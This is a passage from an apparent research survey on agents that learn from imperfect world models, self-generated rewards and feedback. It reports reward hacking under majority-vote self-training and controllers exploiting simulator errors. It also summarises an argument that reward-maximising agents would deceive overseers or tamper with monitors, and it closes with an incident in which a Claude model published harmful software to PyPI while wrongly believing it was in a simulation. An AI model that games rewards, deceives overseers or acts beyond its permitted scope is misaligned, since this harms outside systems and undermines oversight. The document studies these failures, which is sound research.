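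Rare events tend to disappear first. Suppose an accident happens on 1% of a robot's runs, and each new version of its simulator trains on 100 runs generated by the previous version. A set of 100 runs has a 37% chance of containing no accident. If a simulator learns from such a set that accidents never happen, it won't generate any, so later versions can't learn about them.

Errors in common quantities also build up. Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a room from 100 readings with a variance of 1, so that its estimate has an error variance of 0.01. The next model sees only 100 readings simulated around that estimate, and so on. Every generation adds a new error of the same size, so after *k* generations the variance is

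0.01 × k

After 100 generations, the typical error has grown from 0.1 to 1 degree.

If each generation instead trains on all the earlier data, real and simulated, the newest readings make up only 1/*k* of the total. Their contribution to the error is therefore divided by *k*, and the variance is

0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the typical error stays below 0.13 degrees. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression. They also found that keeping the earlier data prevented collapse in experiments with language models and with generators of images and molecules.

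Keeping real data limits the damage, but the simulated data still adds no new facts. The 100 real readings alone give a typical error of 0.1 degrees, and adding simulated ones only increases that error. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as the data set grows. For example, if 10% of the data comes from a simulator whose temperatures are 3 degrees too low, the average will be 0.3 degrees too low however much data there is. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result, which shows only that errors stay limited.

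The robot systems in *VLAW* and *Rollback* avoid the most direct form of this problem by training the simulator only on real recordings. Only the policy trains on imagined runs. The policy needs real data too, since leaving the real attempts out of its training lowered its success rate on *VLAW*'s circle-drawing task. Imagined runs still affect the simulator indirectly, because they shape the policy, which determines what the robot records next.

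### Agreement as a reward

Developers can also train a language model with rewards based on its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every attempt that reached it, so no one had to supply the true answers.

On two sets of training problems, this method roughly doubled the model's accuracy on new problems, which was about as good as training with the true answers. On a third, larger set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model began to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. Its reward jumped as this happened, because its answers now agreed almost perfectly.

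A simple calculation explains the early gains. Suppose the right answer is the most common one on 70% of problems, where the model gives it 60% of the time. On the other 30% of problems, it gives the right answer only 20% of the time, and a wrong answer is more common. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

Rewarding agreement makes the most common answer more likely on every problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of this answer approaches 1, whether or not it is right. If the most common answer is right on 70% of problems, accuracy would rise to 70%, but the model would always get the other 30% wrong. The reward also doesn't depend on the question, so a model that gives the same answer to everything gets the maximum reward. Once the model learns this shortcut, accuracy can fall far below where it started.

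Later studies found the same problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and received full reward both times. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that agreement rose much faster when training used majority voting than when it used true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

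Some newer methods are more stable. *Co-rewarding* (2025) checks a model's answers against its answers to reworded versions of the same question, which kept the accuracy of the vote steady in cases where ordinary majority voting collapsed. But if a model misunderstands a topic, it may give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training before the collapse. They choose when to stop by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, so even this method needs some external measurement.

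### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case for external feedback in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI trained mainly on human data is running out of useful data and can't easily go beyond what people already know. In their view, future agents should learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Rewards should come from measurements of the world, such as a user's heart rate for a health assistant or exam results for a tutor, rather than from a person's opinion of a proposed action.

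One of their examples is AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Like the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained, AlphaProof learned from its own attempts, but the checker could reject a wrong proof no matter how often the system produced it.

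Proof checkers give feedback quickly and cheaply, but most real-world environments don't. Yang doesn't address Silver and Sutton's essay directly, but points out that a single action can take days in machine-learning engineering and that checking a scientific result can take months. By the time a reward arrives, training may have changed the policy so much that the old action is weak evidence about the new policy. For example, if each of 50 updates raises an action's probability by 5%, the probability rises from 2% to 23%. Standard methods correct for such changes by reweighting old data, but this becomes unreliable when the weights are so large.

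For these reasons, Yang wants agents to practise mostly in a world model that real trials keep improving. She compares this to Dyna, an algorithm that Sutton published in 1991. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with world models, so the two proposals differ mainly in how much an agent should practise in the real world.

Real experience also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find its mistakes. The overconfident agent gets all its data from the real world and still settles on a false belief.

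Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Silver and Sutton suggest that people could adjust an agent's reward when they see it causing harm. Byrnes replied that a capable agent trained to maximise its reward would have a reason to deceive or manipulate those people if that earned it more reward. For example, a health assistant rewarded for lowering the user's heart rate could earn more by tampering with the heart-rate monitor than by improving the user's health.

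## Planning with a model known to be imperfect

Even after retraining, a world model will be wrong somewhere, and an agent that plans with it may exploit the errors. Developers can limit how far ahead and where the agent plans, or give the agent a decision rule that accounts for how the model could be wrong.

### An agent that stopped fireballs from forming

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) found an early example of model exploitation in a video game in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters for up to 2,100 time steps, or about a minute. They recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and used them to train a simulator to predict the next frame, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulator.

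In some simulated games, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all. When a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in certain ways, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually takes the agent to states unlike the training data, where the simulator is wrong. The controller could also read the simulator's internal memory, which made the simulation easier to manipulate.

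To remedy this, they made the simulator more random by raising its temperature, which controls how widely it samples among possible next frames. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average survival in the simulator (steps) | Average survival in the real game (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
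| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, so the controller got an almost perfect score in the simulator. In the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which survived for 210 steps. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulator's flaws harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the simulated game too hard to learn from. A developer who looked only at the simulator's scores would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst results in the real game of the five temperatures tested. The best temperature in the real game was 1.15.

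### When a model can be exploited

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, with later rewards discounted, when the environment follows the transition model T. Suppose T is the true model and T′ is the learned one. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

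In other words, π is actually better, but the learned model ranks π′ higher. Only the ranking matters, so a model that overrates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable.

The paper's main theorem applies when the agent can adjust its action probabilities continuously. If two models don't rank all policies identically, and neither gives every policy the same value, then they must rank some pair in opposite orders. Under these conditions, a model that wrongly treats some policies as equally good must also rank some pair the wrong way round. The theorem holds even among policies that are close to optimal, or that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

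The proof uses the fact that a policy's value changes smoothly with its action probabilities. If some small change to a policy raises its true value but lowers its value under the learned model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two models must rank all policies the same way.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It doesn't apply to an agent that chooses from a fixed list of policies, and some imperfect models are safe for such an agent. But no known general condition guarantees that a safe one exists. For reward functions, however, an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues shows that, under mild conditions, any finite list of policies has an imperfect reward function that never reverses the order of two policies.

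The theorem doesn't establish how large the reversal is. The two policies may be nearly identical, and if both are within 0.1 of the best achievable value, choosing the worse one loses at most 0.1. A planner may also choose the best plan despite a reversal. Suppose three plans are really worth 10, 5 and 4, and the model's estimates are 9, 3 and 4. The last two are reversed, but the planner still picks the first. The fireball game shows that a search can find large reversals, but the theorem can't be used to predict how often that will happen.

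### How far ahead it is safe to plan

The same paper also works out when large reversals are impossible. It ignores a reversal unless the two models disagree by more than a tolerance ε in both directions, so that π is really better by more than ε and the learned model rates π′ higher by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. The model's error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states. If γ is the discount factor, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. No reversal larger than ε can occur as long as this horizon is at most

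H(ε, δ) = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for a tolerated reversal of 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.001 | about 33 steps |

Making the model ten times as accurate extends the safe horizon only about threefold. The bound is tight, so no formula based on the same two numbers could guarantee a longer safe horizon.

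Solving for ε shows how large a reversal is possible at a given horizon *H*:

ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 10 steps, the largest possible reversal is about 0.8 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With a horizon of 100 steps, it is about 50 out of 100, so the bound guarantees very little.

The formula is hard to apply directly because δ is a maximum over all states and actions, including untried ones. A model could be exactly right except for one untried action, where its probabilities are off by 0.8. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 would then be about two steps, although the model's average error on test data might be close to zero.

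Planning over a shorter horizon also has a drawback, because the agent gives less weight to distant rewards. A reward of 10 that arrives after 20 steps is worth about 1.2 to an agent with a horizon of 10 steps, but only 0.03 to one with a horizon of 4. A heating controller that planned only one hour ahead would never turn on the boiler early enough to warm the house by morning.

### Short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty

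An agent can take the distant future into account without simulating all of it. In 2019 Michael Janner and colleagues introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each rollout from a state the agent has visited and predicts only a few steps ahead. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of going badly wrong at each step. A 5-step rollout then has about a 90% chance of staying close to reality, compared with about 36% for a 50-step rollout. To account for what happens after the rollout, the agent uses a separate estimate of the last state's value. That estimate can be wrong too, but real data help to correct it. The *Rollback* system also starts its predictions from real states.

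Short rollouts don't help when the first predicted step is already wrong, as it may be for an action the agent has never taken. Two methods from 2020 deal with such actions by making them unattractive. They were meant for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and can't collect more. MOPO, by Tianhe Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

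The agent scores each plan by subtracting λ times its uncertainty from its predicted reward. If one plan has a predicted reward of 10 and an uncertainty of 4, and another has a reward of 8 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the agent picks the second plan when λ is 1 (7.5 against 6) and the first when λ is 0.5 (8 against 7.75). MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, is stricter. In its world model, any action whose outcome is too uncertain leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave.

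Both methods depend on the uncertainty estimate, which usually comes from disagreement within an ensemble. With Singh's robot ensemble, a penalty that was right for one step would be nearly five times too small for 100 steps. When all the models in an ensemble make the same error, they barely disagree, so the penalty is close to zero.

An agent that collects its own data but avoids everything uncertain never gets the observations that would reduce the uncertainty. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, use disagreement in opposite ways for real and imagined experience. When the agent acts in the real environment, disagreement earns it a bonus, so it goes to places the model hasn't yet learned. When the agent trains on imagined rollouts, the system discards those with too much disagreement. They report better results than earlier methods on a driving simulator,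 Atari games, and sets of control and memory tasks. Exploring this way makes sense when real mistakes do little harm, but a robot near a glass shelf would need some limit on the bonus.

### Agents that are given a perfect simulator

Even a perfect world model doesn't guarantee better decisions. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models the option of simulating an action before taking it. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a three-dimensional scene, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions had no errors to exploit.

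| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks on which the model used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

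Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator, and the two that improved gained only one or two points, which could be due to chance. When Qian and colleagues required the models to simulate every action first, average success fell on every task.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify what went wrong. Agents often kept replanning in response to simulated results without making progress, or repeated the same actions in a loop. Others misread the result or lost track of the goal. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess. The researchers suggest that an agent should instead propose several possibilities, simulate each and compare the results.

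The limit on steps may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss. In the paper's procedure, simulated actions count towards this limit as real ones do, so an agent that simulates a lot has fewer real actions left. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, but that could be because they simulated more on difficult tasks.

Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Access to the generator hardly changed accuracy, and GPT-5 never used it. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and had no training in using a simulator, so newer agents may do better. Qian and colleagues recommend training agents to decide when a simulation is worth running, with a penalty for calling the simulator too often.

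### Deciding when every model may be wrong

The penalties in MOPO and MOReL apply to particular actions. An agent may also suspect that every model it can consider is wrong. Economists have studied decision rules for this situation since the 1980s.

The simplest method is the worst-case rule. The agent lists the probability distributions it considers possible, finds each action's lowest expected reward across them, and chooses the action for which that figure is highest. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard, for a reward of 10 if it gets through and 0 if it gets stuck, or take a road, for a certain reward of 8. If the robot thinks the chance of getting stuck could be anything from 5% to 30%, the yard's worst-case value is 7, so it takes the road. The rule doesn't weigh the distributions by plausibility, so the robot plans for a 30% chance of getting stuck even if it thinks that figure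 is unlikely, and it ignores a 31% chance because that is outside the range.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a more gradual rule in 2001. The agent starts from a model *q* and considers every other distribution *p*, but each one carries a penalty that grows with its KL divergence from *q*. The value of action *a* is

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[ u(a, y) ] + (1/λ) · KL(p ‖ q_a) }

where *u* is the payoff, *y* is the outcome and λ is the agent's concern that its model is wrong. One can think of an opponent who changes the probabilities to hurt the agent but has to pay for each change. The higher λ is, the less the opponent pays. The minimum has a simple formula:

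V(a) = −(1/λ) · ln E_q[ e^(−λu) ]

If the robot's model gives a 10% chance of getting stuck, the yard has the following values.

| Concern λ | Value of the yard | Chance of getting stuck that the opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.3 | nearly 100% |

The robot crosses the yard when λ is 0.1 and takes the road when λ is 0.2. The rule scores a plan by its expected payoff in the limit as λ approaches zero, and the score moves toward the payoff of the worst outcome that the model considers possible as λ grows.

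The rule can't protect an agent from an outcome that has zero probability under its model. The KL divergence would be infinite if the opponent gave that outcome any probability, so the opponent never does. If the robot's model rules out a fire in the yard, the robot won't plan for one at any value of λ.

### Concern that depends on past fit

Hansen and Sargent's rule leaves open how large λ should be. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, ties it to how well the agent's models have explained the data so far. After *t* observations, the concern is

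λ_t = LLR_t / (c · t)

Here *c* is a positive constant, and LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the best model in a much wider class fits the data than the best model in the agent's own class. The agent updates its beliefs about its own models by Bayes' rule, then applies Hansen and Sargent's formula to each model and averages the results.

Suppose the learner that considers only coins with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 sees 700 heads in 1,000 flips. A coin with a chance of 0.7 fits this data better than the best coin in the learner's class by about 21.6 units of log-likelihood, or 0.0216 per flip. If *c* is 0.1, the concern is about 0.22. If the learner sees 500 heads instead, a coin in its class fits as well as any other, so the concern is zero.

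Lanzani proved that, for any small margin and any decision problem, some value of *c* gives the agent two guarantees:

- Its long-run average payoff falls at most slightly below the amount it could secure by choosing the action with the best worst outcome. This holds even if its model class is wrong.
- If its model class is right or nearly right, its long-run payoff is at most slightly worse than in the worst self-confirming equilibrium, which could also trap an ordinary agent.

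An agent that simply maximises expected payoff lacks the first guarantee, and one that always assumes the worst lacks the second. Lanzani also considered rules under which the agent's concern about misspecification becomes vanishingly small or infinitely large relative to the average log-likelihood ratio, and showed that there are problems in which all of them fail. If an agent is too forgiving of its models' failures and its behaviour settles, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An agent that demands too much of its models ends up acting on the worst case.

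Both guarantees still allow serious mistakes, because the concern depends only on data the agent has seen. In one of Lanzani's examples, a worker can earn 1 or 2. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2, and earning 2 takes effort worth 0.4, so the real payoffs are 0.75 and 0.6. A worker who earns 2 and believes the tax is flat estimates a rate of 50%. Earning 1 then seems to pay only 0.5, so the worker keeps earning 2.

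In the example, the tax rate also varies at random with a variance of 1, but the worker assumes a variance of 2. This mismatch gives a divergence of about 0.097 per period. If *c* is 0.5, the concern is 0.19. When payoffs follow a bell curve, the formula subtracts λ/2 times their variance, which the worker takes to be 2 for the lower income and 8 for the higher one. The lower income is now worth 0.31 and the higher one −0.17, so the worker switches to earning 1 and stays there. (Lanzani uses *c* = 10, but by this formula the concern would then be only about 0.01, too little to change the choice.)

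The worker has made the right decision for the wrong reason, because the concern came from the mistaken variance, not from the shape of the tax schedule. A worker who assumed the correct variance would fit the data perfectly at an income of 2, feel no concern and keep earning too much. The overconfident agent would also feel no concern, because its model is exactly right at its usual level of effort. The monopolist would be concerned, because sales at its high price keep contradicting its model.

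An agent whose concern about misspecification depends on how well its model has fit past data can also cycle between policies. In another of Lanzani's examples, a central bank's model explains the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank's concern falls and it tries a more aggressive policy. The model explains the results of that policy badly, so the bank's concern rises and it returns to the cautious one.

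### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, goes further by changing what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to every outcome, so an agent in a complicated world will almost certainly leave out the true hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might be only that the chance of rain is between 20% and 60%, which is true if the real chance lies anywhere in that range. The agent averages over hypotheses when it has good reason to assign them probabilities, and applies the worst-case rule to whatever they leave open.

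An agent that plans for the worst case can end up rejecting its own plan after a new observation, even though it made the plan for good reasons. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the infra-Bayesian update rule avoids this. When an observation rules out a branch of the future, the agent keeps the reward it expected there and adds it to the value of the remaining branches.

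Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 90% or 10%, and tails would have paid 10. The coin lands heads, and the agent's next action will earn it some reward *r* below 10. Before the toss, the plan was worth 0.9*r* + 1 if the chance of heads was 90%, and 0.1*r* + 9 if it was 10%. The first value is always lower, so 90% was the worst case. An agent that ignored what tails would have paid would compare 0.9*r* with 0.1*r* and wrongly treat 10% as the worst case. It can avoid this error by keeping the 1 and the 9 in the comparison.

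Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for simple problems in which the agent's actions don't change its situation. In one test, the agent chose between two slot machines, one that paid 1 with a probability of 30% and one that paid 1 with a probability of 70%. In a "risky" world, the 70% machine also had some chance of costing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent didn't assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worst case. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always took the action with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than one that knows which world it is in.

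| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Planning for the worst case protected the agent from a badly wrong prior but gave it no advantage over a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's, although the medians don't reflect the rare catastrophes that the Bayesian agent suffered.

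### Does caution stop an agent from learning?

The results from the safe worlds support a common objection to cautious agents. Each pull of the worse machine loses 0.4 on average, so a regret of 39.6 equals the average loss from choosing it 99 times. In another test, the agent knew only that one machine paid out between 30% and 70% of the time and the other between 40% and 80%. It always chose the second, and would have done so however often the first paid out. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct because the probabilities could change at every step, so past results might be a trap. But if the probabilities were stable, the agent would never learn which machine was better.

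Caution doesn't always have this effect. In *robust bandits*, an agent repeatedly chooses an action without knowing which of many partial hypotheses is true. After each choice, an adversary picks any probabilities that the true hypothesis allows. Suppose the true hypothesis states that selling umbrellas brings in between 5 and 8 a day on average, and selling hats between 3 and 9. The best guaranteed income is then 5, and this is the standard for judging the agent. If V* is the best guaranteed reward per round, the regret after *T* rounds is

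R_T = T·V* − (expected total reward)

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows that for a large class of such problems, an agent can keep its regret after T rounds roughly proportional to √T. If the regret were exactly √T, the average regret per round would be 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm that achieves nearly the same rate in reasonable computing time when the constraints and rewards are linear. It also shows that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient algorithm.

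A simpler algorithm in the same paper shows how a cautious agent can keep learning. The agent starts with a small set of average outcomes that it considers possible for each action. Because the set is small, the worst case for each action looks better than it really is. The agent repeats the action with the best worst case for a block of rounds and averages the results. If that average lies outside the set, the agent enlarges the set to include it, which may make the action look less attractive. The agent is therefore pessimistic about outcomes that its data suggest are possible, but optimistic about everything else. Kosoy and Pathak proved that the agent enlarges the set only a limited number of times, so it can't overrate its actions for long.

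This distinction matters for the central bank that fears an attack on its currency peg. If the bank applies the worst-case rule across both possible risks of attack, 10% and 90%, it values the peg at 0.35 per period and floating at 0.5, so it floats forever. If it treats the two risks as rival hypotheses and starts with the more hopeful one, it tries the peg, as it would under Kumar and Becker's rule.

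The √T guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent finds the best option. The agent may settle for 5 a day from umbrellas even if hats would have brought in 9. Each round also starts afresh in this setting, so a bad choice lowers only that round's reward. That isn't true for a robot that breaks a shelf while testing a hypothesis, because the shelf is still broken in the next round.

Better feedback is a more dependable remedy than adjusting the agent's caution. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studied self-confirming equilibria in which players see only part of what their opponents do and choose actions by a penalised rule like Hansen and Sargent's instead of by expected payoff. Formenti proved that any outcome that can last under more informative feedback can also last under less informative feedback, so better feedback can remove self-confirming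 outcomes but never adds new ones. To remove a particular mistake, however, the feedback has to carry information about that mistake. For example, the central bank would learn nothing about pegs from more precise readings of a floating currency.

Changing how much players dislike uncertainty has no such consistent effect. In one of Formenti's examples, a player can take a safe action that always pays 0.5, or a bold one that pays 1 if the opponent plays left and 0 otherwise. The opponent always plays left, and the player sees this and believes it. To allow for error, the player also considers a lower probability *p* of left, at a penalty of k(1 − p)². The value of the bold action is

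min over p of { p + k(1 − p)² }

If *k* is 1, the minimum is 0.75, so the player stays with the bold action. If the player is more averse to uncertainty and *k* is 0.4, the minimum is 0.4, and the player switches to the safe action. In both cases the feedback is complete and the belief is correct, but the extra caution eliminates an equilibrium in which both players got their highest payoff.

In Battigalli and colleagues' model, agents trust what they have learned about the strategy they use, so more aversion to ambiguity only adds equilibria. Formenti's players can doubt even a result they have seen every time, so more caution can make them abandon a familiar action as well as keep them from trying a new one. Formenti shows that more caution again only adds equilibria if players observe their own payoffs and, when judging an action, consider only errors that its feedback could not reveal.

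## Language-model agents that explain away contrary evidence

Better feedback can correct a false belief only if the agent interprets the feedback correctly. A language-model agent reads each new observation alongside its own earlier words and actions. It may mistake these for evidence about the world, or interpret the observation to fit a plan it has adopted.

### Mistaking an action for an observation

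Language models are sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Developers can turn a sequence model into an agent by training it on records of an expert at work and then carrying out the actions it predicts the expert would take. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Shaking the foundations* that such an agent can delude itself even if it predicts the expert perfectly.

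In the simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

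This works well as long as the model only watches. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. But suppose the model makes the choice itself. It picks box 1 at random, then updates its belief as if the expert had picked it:

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

The model now puts its chance of finding the prize at 100%, although the real chance is 50%. It would have given the same figure if it had picked box 2.

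To avoid this, the agent has to treat its own action as an intervention, which causal theorists write as do(*a*). An intervention sets the action from outside and breaks its link with whatever normally causes it. The expert's choice depended on where the prize was, but the agent's choice didn't, so it was equally likely in both cases:

P(prize in box 1 | do(choose box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½

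The agent still learns from what it finds in the box, but not from the fact that it chose that box. If the agent can see where the prize is before it chooses, both calculations give the same prediction.

An agent that makes this mistake can become more confident after bad results. Ortega and colleagues also describe five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and wins nothing. That result is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the agent should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best by three. But the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one. An agent that mistakes its own choice for the expert's therefore also multiplies the odds by six, so the odds double overall.

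| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that it is the best, if the agent's choices count as evidence | Belief if they count as interventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. Two of the three agents that treated their choices as evidence mostly played a wrong machine. One of them chose the same wrong machine in 19 of the 20 rounds, although it won only five times in the whole run. All three agents that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine.

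A language model's actions include the words it writes. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts its next words from text that includes this guess. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may treat the guess as a fact. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the text makes the truth clear, and large when the text is ambiguous and the model can't look anything up.

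Their remedy needs an expert during training. After the model chooses an action, the expert reveals what they would have done at that point. The model learns to predict the expert's answer, while its own action stays in the history. This resembles the DAgger algorithm, which also collects data in situations the learner has reached. But DAgger was meant for learners that predict the expert imperfectly, while self-delusion affects perfect predictors too. No number of recordings can replace the live expert. If the model opens box 2 in a game where the expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after opening box 2.

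### Retraining on the model's own attempts

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no live expert. They built a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when every switch is in the right position. Ten of the right positions are the same in every game, and the other five change at random. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code and flipped only the switches that needed flipping. A small neural network trained on these games could learn the ten fixed positions but had no information about the other five. When it played, it flipped some of those five and then predicted that the padlock would open, because the padlock had always opened for the experts.

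Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probabilities that the padlock was about to open and the true ones. After training on the experts' games, the divergence was 1.386, or ln 4, the same as for a model that is certain of something with a true chance of one in four. They then had the model play, labelled the games in which the padlock stayed shut as failures, and trained the model on the results. The divergence fell to 0.177.

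The model's success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. Retraining made its predictions far more accurate but couldn't reveal a code that changed in every game. The expert games were still useful, because a model trained only on random play solved just 0.05% of games.

Training a model on its own output can also make it worse, as the generations of Wikipedia text showed. In this experiment, the padlock determined whether an attempt had worked. If the model had judged its own attempts, it would probably have counted many failures as successes and kept its delusion. Douglas and colleagues proved that retraining removes the delusion if the hidden facts vary independently of the model's actions and the new data record what really happened.

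They also found that a model can be wrong about its own future actions. In a game of three rounds, a player chooses diamonds or hearts each time. Three diamonds always win, and starting with hearts wins half the time whatever follows. Any other sequence loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, those who start with diamonds win a quarter of the time, so only a third of all winners started that way. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with diamonds a third of the time. But when it does, it always wins, because every winner who started with diamonds continued with them and the model does the same. The model is too cautious because its first move reflects how often the random players won after starting with diamonds, rather than how often it would win itself.

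Retraining on the model's own winning games corrects this too. The share of games it starts with diamonds rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1. In a test on noughts and crosses against a random opponent, a win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised the model's average score when it went first from 0.71 to 0.83.

### Models that mistook the internet for a simulation

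Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how several Claude models explained away evidence during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. The instructions also didn't list which systems belonged to the exercise. In four incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems.

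In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had correctly recognised that its starting environment was simulated, but it still believed it was in a simulation after it reached the real internet.

Early on, the model noted that a protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and wrong, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic's earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), gives two of the model's reasons. It didn't recognise the authorities that certified its secure connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.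 Any model should expect to see dates later than its training data when people use it. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the software, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

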